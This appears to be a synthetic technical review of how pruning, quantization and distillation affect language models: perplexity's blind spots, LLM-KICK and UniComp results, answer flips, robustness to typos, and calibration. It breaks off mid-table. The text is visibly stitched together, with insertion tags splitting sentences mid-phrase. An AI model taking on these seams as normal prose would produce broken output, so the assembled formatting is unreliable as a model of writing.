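Researchers can score a compressed BERT by counting its correct labels. Text-generating models have no fixed set of labels, so developers of compression methods usually score them by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts existing text. Perplexity takes little compute and needs no answer key, but it can stay nearly constant while the model's answers change.

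### What perplexity measures

The model reads a text, often from Wikipedia, and at each position gives a probability to every token that could come next. The score uses only p, the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of 3 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Here are invented probabilities for the last four words of "The capital of Peru is Lima, a large city":

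| | Lima | a | large | city | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3.02 |
| Compressed | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 3.02 |

A compressed model can give a fact a quarter of its former probability and keep the same perplexity by raising the probability of two ordinary words. If a user asks for the capital of Peru, that model may well name another city. Facts are also rare in running text, so if one token in 50 carries a fact and compression halves the probability of each of those tokens, perplexity rises by only 1.4%.

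Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared Llama 2 13B with four quantized versions token by token. Some tokens became more likely and others less, fairly symmetrically, so the averages stayed close. To show how much individual tokens could change without affecting the average, they added random noise to the log-probabilities of the chat version. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, while the share of tokens that were the model's first choice fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

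That experiment exaggerates the problem. Perplexity can stay exactly the same only because the noisy probabilities no longer add up to 1. A real compressed model rescales its probabilities, which would raise perplexity. Dutta and colleagues offer the noise only as an analogy for compression.

### LLM-KICK: where factual answers broke down

In 2023, several papers reported that a language model could lose half its weights with little change in perplexity. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, checked that claim with a collection of tasks they called LLM-KICK. They used Vicuna, a family of chatbots that its developers made by training Llama on conversations users had shared, and compressed it without any further training. Besides GPTQ quantization, they tried three ways of pruning scattered weights:

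- **Magnitude pruning** deletes the weights closest to zero.
- **SparseGPT** deletes weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate.
- **Wanda** takes into account both the size of a weight and the size of the inputs it multiplies, and deletes the weights that matter least by that measure.

The tasks covered short factual questions (FreebaseQA), multiple-choice questions in more than 50 subjects (MMLU), trivia questions with and without supporting documents, summaries of news stories, and open-ended requests. GPT-4 graded the summaries and the open-ended answers. Jaiswal and colleagues accepted a compressed model on a task if it lost no more than 5% of the original's score. For the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, that meant scoring at least 62.2 on FreebaseQA and 44.7 on MMLU.

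| Weights removed | FreebaseQA: magnitude | FreebaseQA: SparseGPT | FreebaseQA: Wanda | MMLU: magnitude | MMLU: SparseGPT | MMLU: Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| 20% | 66.5 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 30% | 60.8 | 58.5 | 61.2 | 42.2 | 43.7 | 45.5 |
| 40% | 42.1 | 55.5 | 58.2 | 33.9 | 39.5 | 42.5 |
| 50% | 14.0 | 42.9 | 44.7 | 5.0 | 30.8 | 38.6 |

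All three methods failed on factual questions once they had removed 30% of the weights. The margin of failure at that point is small given how much the scores vary. Magnitude pruning scored 61.7 with 10% of the weights removed and 66.5 with 20% removed, although removing more weights should not raise the score. The drop at 50% is far too large to be noise.

Jaiswal and colleagues found no significant change in Vicuna's perplexity until 45% to 60% of the weights were gone. Later work suggests that perplexity is slightly more sensitive to pruning. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B, a related model, on Wikipedia text. Removing 30% of the weights with SparseGPT or Wanda raised perplexity by 5% to 6%, and removing 50% raised it by 19% to 27%. Still, a rise from 5.47 to 5.75 gives little sign that factual answers had already become less accurate.

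The pruned models did much better when the prompt contained the answer. With relevant documents in the prompt, Vicuna-7B stayed within the 5% limit until pruning had removed about 40% of its weights. The pruned models also summarised well, although quality fell faster on longer stories. These results are encouraging for an app that summarises a user's own documents, but less so for one that answers general-knowledge questions from memory.

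Pruning a large model also gained nothing over using a smaller one. Jaiswal and colleagues pruned the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna until it had as many weights as the 7-billion version. The pruned model scored between 31.7% and 46.3% on MMLU, depending on the method, while the 7-billion version scored 46.7%. Quantization seems to be a better way to use the same memory. Llama 2 13B in 8 bits takes about as much memory as Llama 2 7B in 16 bits, and Xu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.92 for the 13B model and 5.47 for the 7B, where lower is better.

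### UniComp: reasoning suffers most

Vicuna is an old model by now, and LLM-KICK has no test of long reasoning. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, tested newer models on more than 40 datasets and included distilled models as well. They express each result as the percentage of the original model's score that the compressed model keeps, averaged over the tests in a category. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

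| Method | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% of weights removed | 83.7 | 68.2 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| SparseGPT, 50% removed | 85.5 | 73.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97.2 | 81.9 | 87.6 | 96.5 |
| Distilled, half the layers | 92.3 | 66.1 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
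| Distilled, narrower layers | 95.1 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 44.7 |

The instruction-following column is the least certain because it comes from a single test, on which the original model scored only 28.3%. The 95% confidence interval for Wanda's 73% runs from 52% to 94%.

Reasoning fell furthest under pruning. The Wanda model kept 40% of its score on average across three tests, but that average understates the damage. It kept about a quarter of its score on two of them, falling from 76.8% to 19.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 30.2% to 7.6% on competition mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, it fell from 33.3% to 23.3%. That is no better than guessing, but it counts as 70% kept and so raises the average.

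In long reasoning, one wrong step can spoil the answer. If a maths problem takes eight steps, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time solves 78% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 85% of the time solves 27%. On one-step problems, the two models would differ by only 12 points. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small quantization errors build up in the same way.

The sample text used to choose which weights to prune also matters. SparseGPT and Wanda normally use general web pages. Using maths and science problems with SparseGPT instead raised the pruned Llama's GSM8K score from 36.9% to 55%. The same switch did not help quantized models and sharply lowered some of their knowledge scores. Lian and colleagues got large gains from reasoning samples, but with a 3-bit model, which had lost far more accuracy to compression.

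In another experiment, the researchers pruned only one region of Llama at a time, such as the attention layers or the first half of the network, and removed 9.6% of all weights. Reasoning scores fell to between 10% and 21% of the original, lower than after removing 50% of weights across the whole model. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, and the two experiments probably differed in more than the number of weights removed.

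Quantized models scored close to the originals on most tests, but the size of the drop varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B kept 95% to 99% of its reasoning score under the three quantization methods, while Llama kept 81% to 88%. Small models, which are the most likely to run on a phone, did worse. Among reasoning models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, quantization lowered the GSM8K score by up to 30%, and pruning left as little as 6% to 25% of it.

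Pruning scattered weights barely improved speed. On a server card, Llama with half its weights set to zero took 938 milliseconds to answer instead of 955, and its file stayed at 15 GB. The 4-bit AWQ version took 661 milliseconds and 5.4 GB. Pruning in a regular pattern that the card can exploit (two of every four weights) cut the time to 588 milliseconds, but the version pruned with Wanda then scored 27.6% on MMLU, barely above guessing.

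### Why the two studies seem to disagree about knowledge

LLM-KICK found that pruned models lose facts early, while UniComp found knowledge the best-preserved ability. Most of the conflict disappears when the same pruning method is compared test by test. The last column removes the effect of guessing, which earns 25% on a four-option test:

share kept above guessing = (compressed score − 25) ÷ (original score − 25)

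| Wanda, 50% of weights removed | Form of answer | Share of score kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B on FreebaseQA | written from memory | 68% | 68% |
| Vicuna-7B on MMLU | one of four options | 82% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU | one of four options | 66% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU | one of four options | 93% | 90% |

Compression seemed to hurt Vicuna's ability to recall a fact more than its ability to pick the fact from a list, but only because guessing still earns points on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, which both studies used, UniComp's Llama lost more than LLM-KICK's Vicuna did. The 84% knowledge score obscures this loss because it averages MMLU with four easier tests, mostly of common sense and school science. Even the Llama model pruned in the regular pattern, which scored close to chance on MMLU, got a knowledge score of 61.

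Compression may harm free recall more than multiple-choice answering. An 8-bit GPTQ version of Vicuna-7B kept its full MMLU score but fell from 65.4% to 60.1% on FreebaseQA. In MMLU, the right option only has to outscore three others, whereas a written answer competes with every name the model could produce. This evidence is weak, though, because the drop is about as large as the variation in scores between pruning levels.

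Jaiswal and colleagues would have failed a model that lost 16% of its score, whereas von Rad and colleagues call the same loss good preservation by comparison with the 60% that reasoning lost. The choice of model mattered more than either study's framing, since Qwen kept more than twice as much of its margin over guessing as Llama did. It is still unclear whether compression damages knowledge or reasoning first, because LLM-KICK has no multi-step maths and UniComp's knowledge tests have no free recall.

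### Other languages and dialects

A quantized model can keep its English benchmark score and still get worse in other languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.4% on the English MMLU both before and after 4-bit GPTQ quantization. On a version of the test in 14 languages, its score fell from 56.0% to 49.3%, well outside the margin of error. With 4-bit AWQ, the score on that version fell by only 1.8 points.

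Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression harms multilingual ability disproportionately. This holds for GPTQ and the distilled models, but for pruning it holds only when the multilingual score is compared with the average of easier English tests. On MMLU alone, pruning with Wanda preserved 66% of the English score and 73% of the multilingual score. They also found no consistent pattern of extra losses in languages with little training text.

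To look for differences within English, Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and on two sets of tweets, one classified as white-aligned English and the other as African American English. Before compression, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 19.0 on the white-aligned tweets and 27.4 on the African American English tweets. The table shows how many times larger perplexity was with 50% of the weights removed by magnitude pruning than with 10% removed. TÜLU 2 is Llama 2 with further training to follow instructions.

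| Model | Wikipedia | Tweets, white-aligned English | Tweets, African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.9× | 6.0× | 12.6× |
| TÜLU 2 7B | 2.6× | 3.2× | 4.2× |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| TÜLU 2 13B | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.3× |

In the two 7-billion-parameter models, pruning did the most damage on the kinds of text the models already handled worst. Perplexity for TÜLU 2 7B rose from 6 to 16 on Wikipedia and from 36 to 148 on African American English, so a developer who tested only on Wikipedia would have missed the larger increase. In the larger models, pruning affected all three kinds of text about equally.

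The compression method matters as well as the size. With SparseGPT, the same increase in pruning from 10% to 50% raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 on all three kinds of text. Quantizing to 8 bits raised perplexity by less than 1% on all three, in all four models. A quantized model therefore keeps the dialect gap it started with, at least as measured by perplexity.

The two sets of tweets differ in subject, names and spelling as well as in dialect, and some of these differences may contribute to the starting gap by making one set harder to predict. The growth figures are more reliable than the starting gap because they compare the same tweets before and after compression, which avoids most of this problem.

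Xu and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B with half its weights removed still predicts white-aligned tweets better than the full model predicts African American ones. They infer that speakers of white-aligned English could get better service at half the price. But removing half the weights does not necessarily halve the price. In UniComp, a Llama model that lost half its weights in a scattered pattern ran barely faster, and the regular pattern that did speed it up reduced accuracy far more. Xu and colleagues also did not test how well the models answer questions written in either dialect.

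Bias scores can also shift unevenly. On a test of social stereotypes, 8-bit quantization left Llama 2 13B's average bias roughly stable, but its score rose by 9.4 points on questions about age and fell by 1.2 on questions combining race and gender.

### Answers that flip while accuracy holds

An average can also hide changes from one question to the next. Dutta and colleagues call it a flip when a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong answer becomes right after compression. If "hurts" counts the right answers that became wrong, "helps" the wrong ones that became right, and N is the number of questions:

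change in accuracy = (helps − hurts) ÷ N

flips = (helps + hurts) ÷ N

Flips resemble label loyalty, the measure used on compressed BERT models, except that loyalty also registers a change from one wrong answer to another. For Llama 2 7B's chat version on MMLU, the two formulas give:

| Quantization | Change in accuracy | Flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8 bits | +0.1 points | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
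| LLM.int8(), 8 bits | −0.3 points | 4.2% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | −2.4 points | 13.6% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | −0.6 points | 7.5% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | −0.6 points | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.8% |

The two 4-bit versions lost about half a point of accuracy but changed the outcome of one question in twelve or thirteen. The 8-bit GPTQ version, which stores weights in 8 bits and keeps activations in 16, reproduced almost every outcome, so these changes are not just an unavoidable side effect of running a model twice.

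Compression corrects about as many answers as it spoils, even though each question has three wrong choices and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. For the chat version of Llama 2 70B, the gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily.

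Their figures for that model show how a 4-bit method would affect 1,000 answers. The original model gets 632 right and 368 wrong. Quantization changes 5.0% of the right answers, so 32 become wrong. It also changes 13.2% of the wrong answers, or 49, and about half of those (24) become right. Chance would correct only one in three, but the share is higher because the correct option was often the model's second choice. Accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, although 81 answers have changed.

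Flips were most common on multi-step problems. An 8-bit Llama 2 70B scored within 0.3 points of the original on GSM8K but flipped on 14% of the questions, compared with 2% of trivia questions. Removing layers from the end of Llama 2 13B also hardly changed its accuracy on MMLU, but flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed.

It is less certain whether users would notice. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 two-turn questions on a ten-point scale. Llama 2 70B scored 7.4 at 16 bits, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.8 and 7.2. Two quantized versions of the 13-billion-parameter model scored about 0.3 points higher than the original, which they attributed to grading noise. Noise of that size could explain part of the larger model's losses, but probably not why all six versions scored lower.

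They also read the answers themselves and found that the 4-bit model ignored instructions more often and rambled more. In one case, the model was told to start every sentence with the letter A and instead capitalised the second word of each sentence. They admit that this reading is subjective. The ten examples they print come from about 30 with similar problems.

A flip is best treated as a warning. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if an app's questions closely resemble the benchmark, because the user gets as many right answers as before. Flips matter more to a developer who has tested an app with the original model and then ships the quantized one, since some of the cases that passed will now fail. *HiFA4* (2026), which covers 4-bit arithmetic on Ascend AI chips, separately reports how many right answers were lost, so that lucky gains on other questions do not hide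 them.

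## Quantized models on typos, slang and other noisy text

A phone assistant has to answer questions full of typos, slang and missing words, but most tests of compressed models use clean text. Ayadi and colleagues tested quantized models on deliberately garbled questions. Quantizing an 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits caused little or no loss of accuracy on these questions, and it often made the model's uncertainty a better guide to which answers were wrong. These results don't fully support their broader conclusion that quantization "enhances the robustness" of language models.

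### Fifteen ways to garble a question

The researchers quantized four Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared six main post-training methods, including GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ, at 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits, though they didn't test every method at every precision. For the noise tests, they mostly used 1,000 questions sampled from TriviaQA, trivia questions that the model answers from memory, and cut each answer off after 20 tokens.

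A program then altered the questions in 15 ways, nine that change characters and six that change words. For "What is the capital of France?", swapping two letters gives "What is teh capital of France?", adding slang gives "What is the capital of France rofl?", and translating a word gives "What is the capital of 法国?". Other alterations insert emoji, repeat words or replace a character with one from a neighbouring key.

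Ayadi and colleagues applied each alteration at two strengths, 4 and 16. The sample question has 24 letters and six words, so 16 changes could alter two thirds of the letters, or every word. They say the alterations preserve the meaning, which is hard to accept for a short question at the higher strength.

Before quantization, the models scored as follows, averaged over all 15 kinds of noise:

| Model at 16 bits | Clean questions | Strength 4 | Strength 16 |
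|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 19.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.9% | 38.4% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.8% | 70.6% | 50.3% |

At noise strength 4, the three smaller models each lost 15 to 17 points of accuracy, which was 43% of the 1B model's correct answers but only 25% of the 8B model's. These figures are averages, and accuracy varied widely between kinds of noise. At strength 16, the 8B model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points across the different kinds.

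### A larger model at 4 bits or a smaller one at 16

A phone has a fixed amount of memory, which a developer can fill with many low-precision weights or fewer high-precision ones. Ayadi and colleagues therefore compared models by total bits, the combined size of their weights. A 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits has the same total as a 16-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The researchers fitted a curve of accuracy against total bits for each precision. On noisy questions, accuracy rose with total bits, and the 4-bit models scored highest for a given total.

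The unquantized scores show why the larger model tends to win. Suppose that 4-bit quantization leaves accuracy unchanged, which is roughly what the researchers found for the 8B model:

| Option | Weights | Clean | Strength 4 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B at 16 bits | 6 GB | 55% | 38% | 19% |
| 8B at 4 bits (estimate) | 4 GB | 69% | 52% | 28% |
| 1B at 16 bits | 2 GB | 34% | 19% | 8% |
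| 3B at 4 bits (estimate) | 1.5 GB | 55% | 38% | 19% |

In each pair, the quantized model takes less memory and answers more questions correctly. The estimates are optimistic, particularly for the 3B model, because quantization usually damages small models more. But at strength 4, the 8B model could lose 13 points to quantization and still match the 3B model, so the choice doesn't depend on quantization leaving accuracy unchanged.

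The 8B model should also generate text at least as fast as the 16-bit 3B model because its 4-bit file is smaller, but it would probably take longer to process the prompt.

To explain why 4 bits came out best, Ayadi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each quantized model's next-token probabilities moved from the original's. They moved least at 8 bits, but a 4-bit model of the same size in memory has twice as many parameters, and the extra parameters helped more than the extra precision. At 2 bits the probabilities moved too far for a larger model to compensate. At 3 bits the shift was clearly larger than at 4, though it shrank as models grew from 1B to 8B. A 3-bit version of the 70B model was about as accurate on noisy questions as the 4-bit version, but the 3-bit weights would fill 26 GB.

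Pruning offered a worse trade-off than quantization. The researchers removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights with SparseGPT and Wanda, and also tried a regular pattern that removes two of every four weights. Accuracy and uncertainty ranking both got worse as they removed more weights. Light pruning did little harm but saved little, and the damage at 50% was smaller in larger models.

The main curves favour quantization because they show only the best-performing method for each model and precision. Each 4-bit result is therefore the best of several scores, while each 16-bit model has only one. Picking the best of five could easily explain a gain of a point or two over the original model of the same size, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between a 3B and an 8B model.

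### Whether uncertainty picks out the wrong answers

An app could warn the user, or send the question to a server, whenever the model seems unsure. That works only if the model is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Ayadi and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, the quantity that some early-exit models use to decide when to stop, and average it over the tokens of an answer. They then calculate the AUCROC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It has a simple meaning:

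AUCROC = the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one

A score of 1 means that every wrong answer is more uncertain than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Here are two invented models that answer the same five questions with the same entropies:

| Entropy of the answer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 | Accuracy | AUCROC |
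|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | 60% | 0.83 |
| Model B | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% | 1.00 |

Model A has two wrong answers and three right ones, which make six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer is more uncertain in five of them, so the AUCROC is 5 ÷ 6. Model B has one fewer right answer but a perfect AUCROC, because the answer it no longer gets right was the one that was more uncertain than a wrong answer in Model A. So a higher AUCROC doesn't mean that a user gets more correct answers. It also doesn't measure calibration, because doubling every entropy in the table would leave both scores the same.

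On clean questions, the unquantized 8B model had an AUCROC of 0.715. Noise lowered it to 0.691 at strength 4 and 0.640 at strength 16, so a warning based on entropy gets less reliable as mistakes become more common. Several 4-bit versions of the model, including those made with GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ, did better than the original on noisy questions. The researchers show this only in plots, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

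At strength 4, no 4-bit method gave both the best ranking (AUCROC) and the best accuracy for any of the three models, so a developer who wants both has to compromise. GPTQ gave the highest AUCROC for the 1B, 3B and 8B models. AWQ gave the highest accuracy for the 1B and 8B models, and HQQ for the 3B.

Ayadi and colleagues also report that reliability peaks at a moderate model size and then falls, while accuracy keeps rising. Much of the fall comes from the 70B model, which is too large for any phone. Its AUCROC was 0.503 on clean questions and, oddly, improved to 0.595 under the strongest noise. Among the three smaller original models, the 3B and 8B had nearly the same AUCROC and the 1B was somewhat worse, so the peak is no reason for a phone developer to avoid the 8B model.

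### Does quantization make a model more robust?

If robustness means how well accuracy holds up on noisy input, the case that quantization improves it is weak. The paper reports that 4-bit quantization "does not degrade the performance" in the 8B results, but the improvement it found was in uncertainty ranking. Its broader impact statement warns that quantization may decrease robustness to this kind of noise.

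The test is also limited. A program generated all the noise, the questions were short, and the answers ran to 20 tokens at most. A check with longer answers used only 100 questions. Researcher Bertrand Charpentier works for Pruna AI, a company that compresses models, and his co-author Stephan Günnemann lists it as an affiliation. An independent test would therefore be useful, though most other work also finds that quantizing to 4 bits does little harm.

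In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) independently tested the stronger claim for programming. They gave 12 models, from 350 million to 33 billion parameters, short programming tasks in their original wording and in altered versions. They capitalised random letters, swapped words for synonyms, or translated the task into German and back. They measured how many more tasks each model failed when the wording was altered, and compared that increase before and after quantization.

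In 126 comparisons, the quantized model lost less performance 65 times (51.59%) and the original lost less 54 times (42.86%), with seven ties. The researchers present this as evidence that quantization often improves robustness, but if quantization made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in three. The comparisons also aren't independent, because the researchers scored the same tasks with two sets of checks.

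On one of the two sets of programming tasks, rewording mostly hurt the quantized Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters less than the originals, but it hurt the quantized 8-billion-parameter model more than the original in every comparison. On the other set, the original models usually held up better at all three sizes, but that set has only 164 tasks, so a difference of one or two can decide a comparison. Quantization does not seem to reliably help or hurt on reworded programming tasks.

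### A wider test of trustworthiness

Hong, Duan and colleagues made the fixed-memory comparison two years earlier in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), with less clear results. They compressed three 13-billion-parameter models, including chatbots and base models, to roughly the size of a 16-bit 7-billion-parameter model, then scored them on an eight-part benchmark covering topics such as privacy and ethics. Two parts are relevant to noisy text. One uses sentences that an attack has altered word by word, and the other uses inputs unlike the training data, such as film reviews rewritten in another style.

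At 8 bits, the 13B models stayed within 3 points of their originals on every part. At 4 bits, the chat version of Llama 2 13B stayed within 5. But the ordinary 7B chat model, at 16 bits, beat the 13B chat model by more than 5 points on both noisy-text parts, despite having less knowledge. Quantization preserved the larger model's behaviour, including its weaknesses.

This conflicts with Ayadi and colleagues' results, where the larger model was always more accurate under noise. Part of the gap may come from scoring. The benchmark counts refusals on the attacked sentences as wrong answers. On questions about recent events, the 13B chat model often failed to put its answer at the start of its reply, so the automatic scorer marked it wrong. The 7B model's advantage was also less consistent in the other two model families. Developers should still compare candidate models on noisy text instead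 of relying on parameter count.

At 3 bits, GPTQ lowered the 13B chat model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by about 8 points and its score on unfamiliar inputs by about 30. AWQ lowered them by no more than about 3 and 5 points. Hong and colleagues found that the GPTQ model had stopped following the instruction to answer "positive" or "negative" and instead wrote "neg", "pos" or nothing. On a separate conversation test, graded out of 10, the GPTQ model's score fell from 7.00 to 2.89, while the AWQ version scored 6.42. The 30-point drop was therefore probably due less to the unfamiliar text than to the model's failure to follow instructions, which a user would also notice on clean text.

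Milder quantization generally lowered accuracy on restyled reviews, but adding a few worked examples to the prompt brought the quantized models back to about the original's level. On attacked film reviews, accuracy with AWQ rose as the number of bits fell, and the 3-bit version beat the original by nearly 10%. GPTQ got worse on attacked text. AWQ's gain resembles the jump in accuracy under attack that 8-bit BERT models showed in 2021, and the evidence for it has a similar weakness, because the attacked sentences were built to fool other models.

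Hong and colleagues also repeated the quantization with different random text samples. With GPTQ, changing only the sample moved some scores by more than 5 points at 4 bits and by as much as 15 at 3 bits. Two model files labeled with the same method and precision can therefore perform differently.

### What ordinary typos do to small models

The noise that people really produce is gentler than random edits. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that makes typing mistakes the way people do, by hitting neighbouring keys, favouring long words and swapping letters typed with different hands. Readers judged 10.0 of 15 English sentences from this program to look natural, against 4.8 of 15 with random edits. The researchers then gave the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma model school maths problems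 in four languages with three kinds of typo:

| Share of words with a typo | Random edits | Keyboard-based typos | Typos from Wikipedia's edit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 42.7% | 36.2% |
| 70% | 12.0% | 38.8% | 16.4% |

The model solved far more problems with the keyboard-based typos, perhaps because its training text contained similar mistakes. Several of the alterations that Ayadi and colleagues used are random edits, so their tests probably exaggerate how much a person's typing errors would reduce accuracy. The tests may be of little use for estimating how much quantization adds to that drop.

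None of the typo studies tested a compressed model, but they show how noise affects models of the size that phones run. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. With typos in 10% of the words, the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma lost 9.9% of its score, the middle one 5.7% and the largest 3.7%. The Qwen models showed no such trend with size. Scores barely fell on deciding whether one sentence implies another, and fell most on multi-step maths. Gemma's average score did not fall in English, but fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian.

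*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) tested nine models on sentences in six languages, with real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history added. After training on each task, the models lost an average of 2.3 to 4.3 points. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, lost the least, but a 300-million-parameter version from the same family came second, ahead of two 7-billion-parameter models from other families. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) also found that larger models kept more of their accuracy as typos accumulated. Size helps, but how a model was trained can matter more, and large models still lose accuracy. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, a large commercial model, lost about as much accuracy as open models did when individual words were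 changed.

The closest match to a phone assistant is a test of short voice-assistant requests, which average about seven words. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters, run at 16 bits, on identifying what the user wanted, such as setting an alarm. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean requests, putting everything in lower case did not reduce scores, and removing punctuation barely reduced them. Typos did far more damage, lowering scores by 1.3 to 25.9 points.

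Scores on clean requests did not predict how much accuracy a model lost to typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean score, 71.8%, and lost 11.7 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.4% and lost 1.3, which put it about one point ahead on requests with typos. The test used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so a repeat could reverse that lead. The 10.4-point difference between the two models' losses is larger than any effect of 4-bit quantization on the 8B Llama's accuracy under noise. For a developer worried about typos, the choice of model probably matters more than the choice between 16-bit and 4-bit versions.

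Zhao and colleagues modelled only physical keyboards, but people make different mistakes on a phone's touchscreen. Autocorrect repairs some of those mistakes and turns others into correctly spelled wrong words, and none of the 15 alterations in Ayadi and colleagues' test imitates such wrong words.

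## Whether compression damages calibration

An uncertainty score can rank a model's answers well and still mislead a user who reads it as a percentage. In most tests since 2024, 4-bit quantization has changed calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, by a few percentage points, raising it somewhat more often than lowering it. The method researchers used to compute confidence often mattered more than the number of bits.

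### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions:

| Average confidence in the bin | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
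|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.13, so the model's confidence is off by 13 points on average. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the last, but ECE doesn't distinguish between the two. ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end, so some studies use adaptive calibration error, which puts the same number of answers in each bin.

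A model can have a low ECE without being useful. If it gives every answer 50% confidence and gets half of them right, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell good answers from bad ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, while the model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. With several options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences over all of them. It also gets worse when a model makes more mistakes, so a rise after compression doesn't by itself show that calibration got worse.

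### What temperature scaling can and cannot fix

The standard repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling. A model gives each option a score s and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of option i = exp(sᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ ÷ T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. If three options score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 2 they are 51%, 31% and 19%. The developer picks the T whose probabilities best fit a few hundred questions with known answers. An overconfident model gets a T above 1.

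Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, so the highest-scoring option stays the same. It can therefore correct confidence that is generally too high or too low, but it cannot restore a right answer that quantization has turned into a wrong one.

### The 2024 evidence of harm

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, used GPTQ to quantize 13 models to 4 bits: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-7B, five sizes of BLOOM and six of OPT, ranging from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested the models on six multiple-choice commonsense tasks, such as HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a short description continues.

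The researchers concluded that quantization generally worsened a calibration error that was already high. In the clearest case, LLaMA-7B's error on HellaSwag rose from 37.8 to 41.9 points. But on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the error fell from 30.1 to 26.7 for the smallest OPT model and from 26.9 to 24.1 for the smallest BLOOM model.

The probability that the models gave to the correct answer fell more consistently. These are the HellaSwag results for the four models with about 7 billion parameters:

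| Model | Probability of the correct ending, original → 4 bits | Confidence in wrong choices, original → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.1% → 59.7% | 95.0% → 95.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | 56.8% → 53.7% | 95.3% → 95.1% |
| OPT-6.7B | 50.4% → 49.8% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
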